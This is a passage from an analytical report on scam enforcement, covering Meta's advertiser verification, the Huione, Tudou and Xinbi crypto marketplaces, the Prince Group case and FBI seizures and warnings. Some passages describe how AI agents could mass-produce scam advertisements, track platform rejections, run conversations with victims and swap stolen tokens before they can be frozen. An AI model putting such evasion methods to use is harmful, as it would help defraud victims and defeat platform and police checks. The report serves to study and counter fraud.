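Google, which faces the same scammers, instead announced universal verification in 2020 and had verified more than 90% of its advertisers by 2025. An internal Meta review of online forums used by fraudsters concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Taiwan's police figures are consistent with that conclusion, with 418 removals from Google in the second quarter of 2025 and 26,074 from Meta. Verification is unlikely to explain all of that gap, because Facebook shows advertisements to people who were not looking for anything, which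 suits an investment scam better than a search page does.

### Meta, the EU and others in 2026

Meta has since moved towards wider verification. In March, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that in November Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan said 50% of advertisers were already verified.

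Large companies buy most of the advertising, so Meta can verify the advertisers behind 90% of its revenue while leaving many small ones unchecked, including scammers with new accounts. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, almost all of it from advertising, so the unverified tenth would be worth about $20 billion a year. That is nearly three times what Meta once estimated it earned from its riskiest scam advertisements. The plan therefore depends on how well Meta can tell a low-risk business from a scammer posing as one.

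On 3 December the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites millions of deceptive advertisements that EU users saw billions of times, and suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

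If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion. Meta estimates that universal verification would cost $2 billion to introduce and up to $9.6 billion in lost sales in the first year. The maximum fine would slightly exceed that total, but Meta would lose sales every year and might be fined only once.

Google has expanded a stricter check in Europe, described in *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe*. Financial advertisers must prove both their identity and their authorisation by the national regulator. Britain also had a strong reason to act, since one of its regulators found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. According to Meta's documents, staff boasted of having stalled regulation in places including Britain.

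Taiwan began enforcing rules aimed at AI. In August it fined Meta NT$5 million over the duty to disclose AI-generated images of people in advertisements and another NT$5 million over its handling of scam advertisements. Meta said it had handled more than 99% of cases within the time limit, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

### Endless advertisements, rented identities

Scammers no longer need skill to write advertisements. Horwitz tested this in November 2025 by advertising a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's AI tool offered ten variants with new pictures and text, including one that promised a "proven system" for steady weekly income. Horwitz declined them. An AI agent could go further and write thousands of versions, track which ones the platform rejected and adjust the rest. Taiwan's ministry reported in September 2026 that scammers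 were already using AI to mass-produce content and frequently switching accounts.

Checking the wording of each advertisement therefore becomes harder, while an identity check is as hard to pass as before. Without an identity check, a banned scammer can return with a new name and birth date. Meta made this even easier at the time, because it banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud and charged likely scammers below that level more for their advertisements. If every account needs an accepted identity, an agent with a million advertisements still needs a new person or company each time the platform bans the previous one.

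But scammers can rent an identity. Horwitz placed the test advertisements through three small agencies that sublet accounts belonging to Meta's large Chinese partners, and told the agencies that the advertisements would break Meta's rules. Each agency charged $30 or less, in cryptocurrency, to set up an account. More than 20,000 people saw the advertisements, and over three dozen enquired. If Horwitz spent the whole planned budget of about $300, each enquiry cost at most $11, including the account fees, which is a trivial expense for a romance-baiting gang.

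When Meta's software flagged an advertisement from a large Chinese agency, Meta left it running until a person had reviewed it, which could take days. Consultants working for Meta found that sellers in China used AI to produce fake documents in case the company asked for proof. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned advertising from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

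Verification obstructed even this route, because Meta's system would not let Horwitz's rented accounts advertise in Taiwan or Singapore. To advertise there, a scammer would need an identity that passes the local check, from a paid stand-in, a stolen document or a real company. One such company was an advertising firm in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, which published large numbers of scam advertisements that impersonated investment experts. Prosecutors and police broke up the group after Meta passed on what it had found. A check on the firm's identity would not have stopped it, but the firm had an address where police could look for it.

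How well verification works against AI agents will depend on how quickly a platform links one bad advertisement to everything else under the same identity. A scammer may lose money on a $300 identity that lasts for one advertisement, but an agent can test thousands of advertisements with one that lasts for a month. Taiwan's ministry has asked platforms to tighten checks on high-risk accounts, maintain blacklists and find related accounts.

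Since 30 October 2026, Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for changes its AI makes to their advertisements (Rijo 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). When the account is rented, the person responsible may be someone neither Meta nor the victim can find.

A seller of fake AI trading agents needs advertisements as much as any other investment fraudster. An identity check would not test the promised profits, but a licence check like Google's could exclude the seller if the platform recognises the agent as a financial product. Neither check helps when a chatbot recommends a fake shop it found through search, because no one has placed an advertisement.

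Advertiser verification also does not cover free posts, and some Taiwanese fraud seems to have moved there. King of Computer Media reports that losses to scams through online posts and single-page shops rose by 733%, and cases by 56%. The article does not give the starting date for the comparison, so an unusually quiet baseline may exaggerate the rise. In one type of scam, criminals used posts on Threads, another Meta platform, to offer cheap farm produce and fan merchandise. Meta suspended more than 7,900 Threads users over such scams between June and late August 2026. An AI agent could write the posts, answer the replies and open new accounts, and Taiwan's advertising rules would not require anyone to show identification.

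## The closure of the Huione scam marketplace

Scammers who cannot pass an identity check can buy accounts and other people's identities, often on a guarantee marketplace. The largest, Huione Guarantee, handled at least $31 billion between its launch in 2021 and its closure in 2025. AlphaBay, an earlier criminal market, handled about $1 billion. Both figures come from Tom Robinson, a founder of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, in RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*. Telegram removed Huione's chat groups in May 2025. Within six weeks, a rival was handling as much money as Huione had been.

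### How a guarantee marketplace works

A criminal who pays a stranger for stolen data cannot go to court if the data never arrives, so the marketplace holds money from both sides. A merchant first pays a deposit in USDT, Tether's stablecoin, and the operator then gives the merchant a Telegram group to use as a shop. According to the tracing company TRM Labs, in *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*, sellers of phishing kits and malware typically deposited a few thousand dollars' worth with Huione, and money launderers 20,000 to 70,000 USDT.

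According to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* (2026), a customer who wants to buy enters a chat room with the merchant and one of the operator's administrators. The customer pays the operator, who releases the money after the merchant delivers. If the merchant cheats, the administrator can compensate the customer out of the deposit. Many users also keep their USDT in wallets that the marketplace supplies without any real know-your-customer check.

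Launderers, data thieves and software developers all sell this way. Some merchants even sell the electrified shackles that scam compounds use on trafficked workers.

### Telegram's ban and the return of trade

Huione Guarantee belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that also owned a payment company, Huione Pay. On 1 May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, named the group a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed cutting it off from American banks. On 13 May Telegram removed thousands of channels belonging to Huione Guarantee and a smaller competitor, Xinbi Guarantee. Huione announced that its marketplace was closing.

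When it closed, Huione encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, another marketplace it had bought 30% of in December 2024. TRM Labs found that Tudou's daily inflows rose almost 70-fold and that former Huione merchants were using the same wallets as before. Xinbi reopened on Telegram under its old ID, and its daily inflows rose by almost 90%.

The table combines monthly figures for the three markets. Huione's turnover before the ban and its rivals' turnover afterwards come from the crypto news site ForkLog. Xinbi's earlier figure is based on Elliptic's estimate, reported by BeInCrypto, that it took in more than $1 billion in the last quarter of 2024. Tudou's earlier figure is calculated from the 70-fold rise, and Xinbi's 2026 figure is calculated from Robinson's estimate of $35 million a day.

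| Monthly trade | Before the ban | Later in 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | $1.4 billion | Near zero | Closed |
| Tudou | About $16 million | $1.1 billion | Closed |
| Xinbi | Over $330 million | Over $850 million | About $1.05 billion |
| All three | About $1.75 billion | About $1.95 billion | About $1.05 billion |

Telegram's ban therefore did not reduce the three markets' combined trade, which was about a tenth higher later that year. Trade also recovered quickly, with Tudou's inflows matching Huione's old volume by 23 June, according to Elliptic data reported in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*.

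The data also help separate the effects of the ban from those of the Treasury's order, which Koven's Senate testimony did not distinguish. The order named the whole group, yet Huione Pay's volume rose by 50% after the ban and then settled about 10% above its old level, because merchants on Tudou still needed its wallets. The Treasury's announcement therefore did not frighten customers away, at least in the first weeks, when it was only a proposal. FinCEN issued the final rule in October.

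Tudou closed in early 2026 for a different reason. Chinese law enforcement was putting pressure on the people behind these businesses, and had just taken custody of the chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate accused of running scam compounds. By then Tudou had processed $14.6 billion, almost all of it after Telegram's ban. After the closure, Xinbi's monthly trade rose by about $200 million, less than a fifth of what Tudou had been handling each month. Smaller markets took an unknown share of the rest.

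Xinbi kept its lead until September. Britain had sanctioned it in March, and the United States did the same on 9 September. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that a court had authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, which then had more than 4,600 merchants. The US government also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's help, and Telegram banned Xinbi the same day. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make that very hard.

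### How the tracing companies' counts differ

Elliptic estimates Xinbi's lifetime trade at $24 billion, according to Reddick, while TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) gives more than $36 billion. TRM's total seems to count the same money both when it arrives and when it leaves, because TRM estimates that Xinbi received only $17 billion. Its February figures, $17.9 billion processed and $8.9 billion received, also have a ratio of about two to one. Elliptic's total lies between TRM's two, so the companies have probably also identified different wallets.

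They agree much better on Xinbi's recent pace. TRM Labs' *UK Becomes First Country to Sanction Xinbi* (2026) gives a total of $24.2 billion on 26 March. An increase of $11.8 billion by 9 September is about $70 million a day. If half of that is money leaving, the other half is $35 million a day, the same as Robinson's figure. Comparing totals from different dates is less reliable, though. TRM's total rose by $6.3 billion between February and late March, or more than $100 million a day, which suggests that the company had added newly identified wallets.

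Elliptic and TRM disagreed most over Huione just after the ban. Elliptic found that Huione's inflows fell almost to zero, while TRM still counted about $30 million a day, half the 2024 peak and no lower than immediately before the ban. Tudou's trade ran through the same kind of wallets, so TRM may have attributed some of it to Huione. By February 2026, TRM also put Huione's decline at nearly 100%.

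Chainalysis, Koven's employer, estimated that sellers of scam technology received at least $375.9 million in 2024, according to The Hacker News. Even if all those sales had gone through Huione, they would have been about 2% of a year's trade at $1.4 billion a month. Most of the rest was probably laundering. A launderer who turns $1 million of stolen USDT into cash adds $1 million to the marketplace's volume but earns only a commission, so the $31 billion is neither Huione's income nor the amount scammers stole.

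### Whether closing a marketplace does any good

Robinson says closing these markets one at a time is futile because dozens of identical ones are ready to replace them. The Cryptonomist's *Huione-linked tudou guarantee winds down after $130M USDT refunds, says Bitrace* (2026) reports that Tudou returned more than $130 million to its merchants as it closed. A merchant who gets a deposit back can pay it to the next operator, so moving can cost very little.

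Vendors can move between marketplaces in an orderly way, as Tajin Group did. Tajin, which sells phishing, card theft and laundering services, traded on Dabai from May 2025 to April 2026 and opened on Xinbi around May 2026. According to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026), the marketplaces allow vendors to use only one at a time, and Tajin closed its first shop before opening the second. It had also traded at least 100 Telegram usernames, along with phone numbers that need no SIM card. Dabai itself benefited from the closures. Recorded Future's *Evolution of Chinese-Language Guarantee Telegram Marketplaces* (2026) describes it as a major market by February 2026, with a structure much like Huione's.

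TRM Labs argues that closures still do damage, because these businesses depend on trust and because stolen money is easier to follow once it no longer passes through a marketplace's wallets. TRM sells tracing services, so it has an interest in this argument, but some evidence supports it. Huione tried to move its users to another messaging app, ChatMe, but few went. Administrators on other apps admitted they were overwhelmed and warned that service would get worse.

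The confusion after Tudou's closure supports the same conclusion. In *The Tudou Succession*, d'Eon (2026) found that three marketplaces, Ouyi, Tiancheng and Timi, each announced they had acquired Tudou's assets. Tiancheng did take over Tudou's real channels, which had more than 570,000 members. But Ouyi and Tiancheng both advertised the purchase of about 1,800 merchant groups, and at least one of the three operators' claims appears to be invented. False claims like this make it harder for a merchant to decide whom to trust with 50,000 USDT. Competition also made moving cheaper, however, since Tiancheng offered Tudou's former merchants three months without service fees.

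Pressure on owners and payment firms reduced trade more than Telegram's ban had. After Tudou closed, the combined trade of the three big markets was about 40% below its level before the ban. The fall across all markets is smaller, because that total leaves out the growth of Ouyi, Tiancheng, Dabai and others. Some of the fall could also be due to raids on compounds, which were disrupting the scammers' business at the same time.

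The authorities also targeted the systems the operators would have used to recover. Since June 2025, Xinbi had been steering its merchants towards SafeW, an encrypted messaging app, and XinbiPay, a new wallet. The American sanctions of September 2026 covered the developers of both. Three months earlier, the Justice Department had seized a cloud computing account that hosted Huione's internal systems, though the marketplace had already been closed for a year.

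The $52.8 million seized in September equaled only a day and a half of Xinbi's trade, but $12 million of it was in wallets that collected merchants' payments, so some merchants may have lost money that Tudou would have refunded. If such losses continue, operators would probably have to offer better terms to attract deposits, and launderers would probably charge more. The launderers' commission would be a better measure of enforcement than trade volume, which can recover even while scammers pay more for each transaction.

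### Telegram's reason for allowing the markets

When Telegram removed Huione's channels, it said its terms forbade scamming and money laundering and that it always removed such activity when it found it. But when Xinbi returned, Telegram said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around "capital controls", the government's limits on moving money abroad.

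Some customers probably do use the markets to evade China's limits on moving money abroad. A saver in China who wants dollars abroad can buy USDT from a merchant with yuan, and the blockchain would not show the motive. The trade can still be harmful, because the merchant may be selling USDT that a scammer stole and paying the scammer in yuan. In that case, the saver's wish to evade the limits helps make the laundering possible. Evading the limits also cannot explain the shops selling stolen personal data, and Robinson describes Xinbi as almost entirely dedicated to enabling scams.

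Xinbi had more than a year to grow because Telegram tolerated it. Elliptic had estimated its lifetime trade at $8.4 billion in May 2025, so about $15.6 billion of the $24 billion came after that, less any older trade that Elliptic identified later.

### What the sales of AI tools show

The markets' merchants also sell AI software for swapping faces, cloning voices and impersonating people on video calls. Chainalysis estimated that AI sellers' income grew by 1,900% a year from 2021 to 2024. That is a twentyfold increase each year and an 8,000-fold increase over three years, which is possible only from a tiny base. If these sellers are included in the $375.9 million that all scam-technology vendors received in 2024, they took in at most $47,000 in 2021.

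Chainalysis also compared scams that had paid an AI vendor on the blockchain with scams that had not. Those that had paid took in $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken in by the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* (2026). Chainalysis infers that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and persuade them better.

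The gap in earnings could exist even if the tools were useless. Suppose scams earn either $5 million or $500,000, and AI tools don't change what they earn. If 60% of the scams that buy AI tools are large, and only 5% of the others are, the buyers average $3.2 million and the rest $725,000. Large gangs have more money to spend on software and more staff to use it, so they are probably more likely to buy AI tools, though nobody knows by how much.

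Chainalysis's detection method may widen the gap further, because it can link a scam to an AI vendor only through wallets it has identified. The more of a gang's wallets it knows, the more income it can count and the more likely it is to find a payment to a vendor. A gang with one known wallet may appear to earn little and use no AI because most of its transactions go through wallets Chainalysis hasn't identified.

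Other errors make AI look less useful than it is. The compound workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day, and a gang can run an open-weight model without paying any vendor in crypto. Chainalysis would put such gangs in its comparison group even though they rely on AI.

A better test would follow the same scams before and after their first purchase, and compare them with scams of similar size that bought the tools later. A jump in income that began only after the purchase would be good evidence that the tools helped, especially if the gang did not hire more people or buy more victims' details in the same month. Without such a test, we can't use the $3.2 million figure for gangs that buy AI tools to estimate how much the tools earn them.

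### What could replace the marketplaces

An AI agent that writes software could make some of these purchases unnecessary. The successors to Tudou advertise website building, chat scripts, graphic design, automated accounts and face swaps, but d'Eon's list of their services also includes many things that no model can generate. A scammer still needs SIM cards registered in somebody's name, accounts with a history, bank cards, and people who will turn USDT into cash. An agent that can break into a company's systems could, however, steal data that the scammer used to buy.

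Technology is probably only a few per cent of the marketplaces' trade, so agents that build their own tools would take little business from them. They would do more damage to the evidence, because payments to AI vendors would disappear from the blockchain. Chainalysis's count of technology sales might then fall even as scammers used more technology.

Small shops could take over part of the remaining trade. The security company Rapid7 found that after the police closed large underground markets, buyers moved to specialist sites, Telegram channels and direct deals, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026). Finding and comparing dozens of sellers takes a person time, but an agent could save scammers most of that time, so breaking up a marketplace may inconvenience them less in future.

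Small shops do not solve the problem of trust, however. A program on a blockchain can hold a buyer's payment, but it cannot verify that a courier has handed over a bag of cash. Someone still has to judge disputes and keep the deposits, and that person can be arrested or have the money frozen. Bots already track balances and escrow accounts on Telegram, and an agent could take over some of the operator's work, making a new marketplace cheaper to start.

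A new marketplace would still need customers. In an advertisement, Tiancheng said it had paid $1 million for Tudou's main channel and $360,000 for more than 1,800 merchant groups, or about $200 each. These prices may be inflated, but they suggest that a large audience is worth far more than the shops. An agent can open 1,800 groups in an afternoon, but it cannot fill them with half a million buyers. Telegram can destroy such an audience by removing the channel, unless it lets the operator return under the same ID, as it did with Xinbi.

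## Raids, seizures and warnings: the Prince Group and the FBI's scam-centre operation

Scam compounds buy data, software and money laundering on marketplaces like Huione's. Each compound is a physical site with workers, so police can raid it. Investigators can seize the money it has taken, or warn its victims before they send more. The FBI does all three in a campaign called Operation Blackout. In November 2026 its director, Kash Patel, credited the campaign with seizing nearly $17 billion and preventing more than $690 million in losses, according to the Justice Department (2026). One case against a Cambodian company accounts for most of the $17 billion.

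### The Prince Group's compounds

The Prince Group is a conglomerate whose public business includes property, banking and tourism. In October 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn charged its founder and chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. According to the Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, Chen secretly ran compounds where trafficked workers were held behind high walls and barbed wire and carried out romance-baiting scams under threat of violence. Chen and other executives allegedly bribed officials to keep the police away.

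Prosecutors rely heavily on Chen's own records. The Justice Department's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), a separate suit over the company's bitcoin, alleges that the group ran at least ten compounds. A ledger for one compound listed the building and floor for each fraud, including scripted chats with Europeans and Americans. Other files showed "phone farms", automated call centres with thousands of phones and millions of mobile numbers. The group had therefore automated some of its contact with victims without AI agents.

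No court has tried these allegations. Chen was at large when prosecutors brought the charges, and China took Chen into custody in early 2026, so there may never be a trial in Brooklyn.

The Prince Group was also a landlord. *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Zhao Hui, who had leased a scam compound from the group and paid it fees. A tenant like Zhao can rent from someone else if the landlord goes to prison. The Treasury also sanctioned two leaders of the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, a Myanmar militia. The two leaders own land along the Thai border and provide security for compounds there.

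### Raids and arrests

American agents need the host country's police to raid a compound abroad. In Dubai, local police and the FBI arrested 275 people at nine compounds that allegedly took in $6 million a year each, according to Fox News' *FBI seizes record setting 8 billion cryptocurrency amid intercontinental scam compound crackdown*. Together the nine would have taken in $54 million a year, less than 1% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to crypto investment fraud in 2025. Six of those arrested were to face charges in the United States.

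Operation Blackout has dismantled more than 29 compounds. The wider American crackdown is much larger, but most of its cases may have little to do with compounds. President Trump signed an executive order on 6 March 2026 telling agencies to act against cybercrime and fraud, and by 24 November the Justice Department had taken action in over 400 cases against more than 800 defendants. *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026) describes several of these cases, including one in which gang members in Georgia prisons allegedly used smuggled phones to demand fines from people for missing jury duty, and another in which a Peruvian call centre threatened Spanish speakers with deportation unless they bought English lessons. The Justice Department's total combines new charges with extraditions, verdicts and sentences, so it probably includes people charged before the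 order.

Some operators respond to raids by moving. Prosecutors say that two Chinese nationals who managed the Shunda compound in Myanmar were trying to open another in Cambodia, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI and International Agencies Shut Down Scam Centers, Arrest 276 People* (2026). The FBI has found compounds in Africa and the Middle East, as well as Asia, with alleged links to Chinese organised crime. Raids in Southeast Asia may have pushed the gangs out, but the gangs could also have expanded while business was good.

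Nobody has yet published full-year losses for 2026, so it is too early to measure the effect of the latest raids. In February 2025 an earlier multinational crackdown targeted compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand, including the large KK Park, but Koven testified that 2025 was still a record year for crypto scams worldwide. Scams might have grown even faster without the crackdown, and compounds in other countries could have made up for what those in Myanmar lost.

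Stopping the workers reduces the money coming in, at least briefly, since pig-butchering receipts fall during the Chinese New Year holiday. A raid that closed enough compounds at once should have a similar effect, but the raids so far have reached a tiny part of the workforce. Operation Blackout has helped more than 2,200 trafficked workers return home, while prosecutors quote an estimate that more than 350,000 people work in online crime in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. If both numbers are roughly right, the operation has brought home about 0.6% of them.

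Not all workers released from compounds get home. Photographs from February 2025 show some crossing a river towards Thailand and others stranded at KK Park after the crackdown. The FBI counted the people it helped to return, but there is no comparable figure for those who were stranded or recruited again by another gang. The raids were worthwhile for the workers who got home, whether or not scam losses fell.

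### How investigators find coins and take them

To recover scam money, investigators have to trace the coins through the blockchain and then gain control of them. Prince Group associates allegedly tried to hide the trail by splitting large sums among scores of addresses and then collecting the pieces again in a few. Every transfer stays on the ledger, so this slows investigators more than it stops them. Lyngaas reports in *US seizes record $225 million from crypto investment scammers* that the scammers in that case made hundreds of thousands of transactions. The $225 million comes to over half a million dollars for each of the more than 400 known victims, so some of it probably belongs to people investigators have not identified.

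Bitcoin mining can make stolen money harder to trace. Miners receive new coins as payment for the computing that verifies transactions. A new coin has no previous owner, so nothing on the blockchain connects it to a victim. Prosecutors say that the Prince Group paid for its mining with stolen money, and that Chen boasted of considerable profits "because there is no cost". Linking mined coins to fraud requires other evidence, such as the diagrams Chen kept of how some of the money was laundered.

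The way to take coins depends on where their owner keeps them:

- A court can order an exchange to hand over coins that it holds for a customer.
- The issuer of a stablecoin such as USDT can freeze tokens in any wallet, even one that the scammer alone controls.
- Bitcoin in a private wallet has no issuer or exchange behind it, so nobody can move it without the wallet's private key.

Chen personally held the keys to the private wallets containing the Prince Group's 127,271 bitcoin. The United States already had the coins when it announced the charges, but did not explain how it had got them. Fox News connects the seizure to Chen's arrest, which cannot be right because Chen was still free at the time. Police cannot assume that the method used to seize the coins will work against other gangs.

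A freeze only stops coins from moving. Before prosecutors can return money to victims, they must persuade a court to transfer ownership to the government, a process called forfeiture, according to the IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency from Chinese transnational criminals* (2026). In the Prince Group case, prosecutors sued the bitcoin itself, so the suit can proceed without a conviction.

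Bitcoin can lose value during a lawsuit. The Prince Group's was worth about $15 billion in October 2025 and just over $8 billion by mid-2026. Stablecoins hold their value, so freezing USDT more reliably preserves what victims lost.

### Where the $17 billion comes from

At its October 2025 value, the Prince Group's bitcoin makes up about 88% of the FBI's "nearly $17 billion" in seizures, so the other seizures total less than $2 billion. The Prince Group seizure also came five months before the executive order that the Justice Department credits for its results.

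The FBI's total has changed with the way it values the bitcoin. *Inside Operation Blackout* (DiMella, 2026) reports that the FBI announced $8 billion in seized cryptocurrency in mid-2026, but that Patel was claiming roughly $17 billion by 30 September. New seizures cannot account for the difference. The Homeland Security Task Force (2026), a permanent network of federal and local agencies, reported just over $15 billion of virtual currency seized in cases of every kind over the whole fiscal year to September. The FBI most likely went back to valuing the bitcoin at its price on the day it was seized. At the mid-2026 price, its total would be about $10 billion.

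The Scam Center Strike Force, which prosecutors in Washington set up in 2025, gives a better idea of ordinary seizures. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force* page put its total seizures at $1.08 billion on 24 November 2026, up from more than $580 million in February. That is an increase of about $500 million in nine months, or a little more than $55 million a month, compared with reported losses to crypto investment fraud of $600 million a month in 2025.

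| Amount | Period | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto investment fraud reported to the FBI | 2025 | $7.2 billion |
| Prince Group bitcoin at its October 2025 value | One seizure | About $15 billion |
| The same bitcoin at its mid-2026 value | One seizure | Just over $8 billion |
| Strike Force freezes and seizures | To November 2026 | $1.08 billion |
| Money returned by court orders won by the Justice Department's computer crime section | Since 2020 | Over $350 million |

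The last figure, from HSToday's *Justice Department Announces Seizure of Tai Chang Scam Compound Domain*, comes to about $60 million a year, less than 1% of one year's reported losses. Victims can recover money in other ways, but most of what the government seizes is still far from reaching them. Markovic lists the Federal Trade Commission's refunds of almost $3 billion with the crackdown's results, but they are a poor guide to crypto scams because the agency pursues deceptive businesses of all kinds.

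Police in other countries also seize much less than the Prince Group headline suggests. An Interpol operation across 97 countries led to 5,811 arrests in the first four months of 2026 and intercepted $293 million, according to OCCRP's *Interpol* (2026). The operation identified more than 142,000 victims, so it intercepted about $2,000 per victim.

Seizures work best when the victim reports the theft immediately. In November 2026 the United States sued to recover more than $1.1 billion of the $6 billion that North Korean hackers had stolen from the exchange Binance a month earlier, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). An exchange notices when its coins vanish, but scammers may show a romance-baiting victim invented profits for months while they launder the money.

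### Warning people who are still paying

The FBI tries to reach such victims through Operation Level Up, which its San Diego and Phoenix offices began in 2024. Once investigators have traced a scammer's wallet, they can look for recent payments into it from other victims. An exchange can often identify the customer who made each payment, and the FBI can then contact that person before the next transfer.

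By April 2026 the FBI had notified 8,935 people, 77% of whom had not known they were being scammed. It estimated that the warnings had saved them $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). The November figures were more than 11,000 people and $690 million.

Neither announcement explains how the FBI estimates the savings, but both totals work out at about $63,000 per person warned. The FBI may be multiplying the number of warnings by a fixed average. If so, the growth from $562 million to $690 million shows only that it warned more people, not that the later warnings were as effective as the earlier ones.

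The estimated saving of $63,000 per person warned is plausible but probably too high. Complaints about crypto investment fraud in 2025 reported average losses of roughly $100,000, so the FBI's estimate assumes that the average person it warned would otherwise have lost a further sum equal to more than half of that. Some of the 23% who already knew about the scam would have stopped anyway. If the warnings saved that group nothing, the others would have had to save an average of about $82,000 each to reach the same total. The FBI could test its estimate by comparing the later losses of people it warned with those of victims it identified in the same week but could not reach.

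Even with that doubt, warnings compare well with raids. If the FBI's figure is right, warnings save victims about $250 million a year, more than four times the annual takings of the nine Dubai compounds. Half that amount would still be more than twice the compounds' takings. But the FBI has warned only 11,000 people in more than two years, while it received nearly 72,000 complaints about crypto investment fraud in 2025.

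### The November 2026 centre against overseas scams

The US government now wants to issue warnings faster and on a larger scale. On 18 November 2026 the Homeland Security Task Force announced the Threat Disruption Center, through which police and companies will share intelligence about scams. According to the official statement that Greig quotes, the intelligence can lead to "pausing victim payments; taking down malicious web domains; or banning social media accounts". Companies can take these steps under their own terms of service while police continue with investigations and court orders.

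In May, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others had tried this approach during a "Disruption Week", using shared data to find and cut off scammers on their own networks, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results of U.S. & private industry*. Starlink, the satellite internet company, had separately suspended more than 7,000 terminals in Myanmar after the FBI gave it location data. None of these actions required a foreign government's permission to enter a building.

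The government is paying the tracing company TRM Labs about $95 million for a year of support, including an AI platform to sort victims' reports, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Unveils Project to Combat Cybercrime* (2026). It awarded the contract without competitive bidding, and TRM's rival Chainalysis challenged the award in court and lost. If each warning saves the $63,000 per person that the FBI reports, the contract would pay for itself after about 1,500 additional warnings.

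TRM reports that the centre has moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites, added over 6,600 wallet addresses to a screening network and identified 101 fraud networks. These figures measure activity, and they come from the company that receives the contract. Scammers can easily replace a website, so the addresses may matter more, because an exchange that screens against them can stop a payment before it leaves. Better measures of the centre's success would be how many payments were stopped and whether the victims later paid by another route.

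### What police could still target if agents did the work

If AI agents took over the conversations with victims that occupy most of a compound's staff, the remaining managers and launderers could work from ordinary flats. Raids would be harder to plan and would catch fewer people. But gangs would also traffic far fewer people into compounds, which would be a gain even if scam losses did not fall.

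Police would also have fewer insiders to testify, but an agent leaves records, possibly of every conversation. Police who seized its server might learn more from those records than from questioning frightened workers. A server is harder to find than a walled compound, though, especially if the gang rents computers in several countries under false names.

Authorities already have ways to attack a scam's computers. The Brooklyn district attorney's office recently disrupted more than 240 fraudulent crypto websites and 112 servers belonging to an Eastern European group. In August 2026 Trump ordered a programme of cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, with private companies taking part under government control, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). These operations could reach gangs in countries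 that refuse to arrest them. But a gang that uses AI agents could restore them from a copy on another server, whereas a raided compound has to find new workers.

Scam receipts fall during Chinese New Year, and the size of the drop could help investigators see how far gangs have automated. If agents replace the people who write the messages, receipts should fall less. A smaller drop would be stronger evidence for automation than an unchanged drop would be against it, because receipts could still fall for other reasons, such as launderers taking the week off.

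Seizure depends much less on who writes the messages. Scammers would still have to cash out, and Tether can freeze USDT whether a trafficked worker or an agent persuaded the victim to send it. The weak point is speed, because an agent could watch for each payment and immediately swap the tokens for something no issuer can freeze. Stone (2026), in *Threat Disruption Center*, quotes Heith Janke, a senior FBI official, as saying that every hour before a response gives criminals "more time to launder stolen funds". A freeze that waits for a victim's complaint would nearly always come too late against such an agent. A freeze triggered automatically by a payment to a known scam wallet might come in time, but it would sometimes block honest users' money.

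Warnings would also still work, because agents do not hide the payments, but the number of victims would make them harder to deliver. An FBI employee can spend an hour on someone about to lose $63,000, but not on each of a thousand people about to lose $35. Banks and exchanges would have to send most warnings automatically, and scammers could imitate them convincingly. Stone advises people to check any such call with their local FBI office, which would be impractical if millions of people received one.

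Operation Level Up's warnings depend on victims paying repeatedly over weeks. A business's payment agent that accepts a fake invoice may pay once, in seconds, leaving no time for a warning. Investigators can trace the money afterwards, but only a check before payment could prevent the loss.

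## Limits on crypto cash machines and refunds for scam victims

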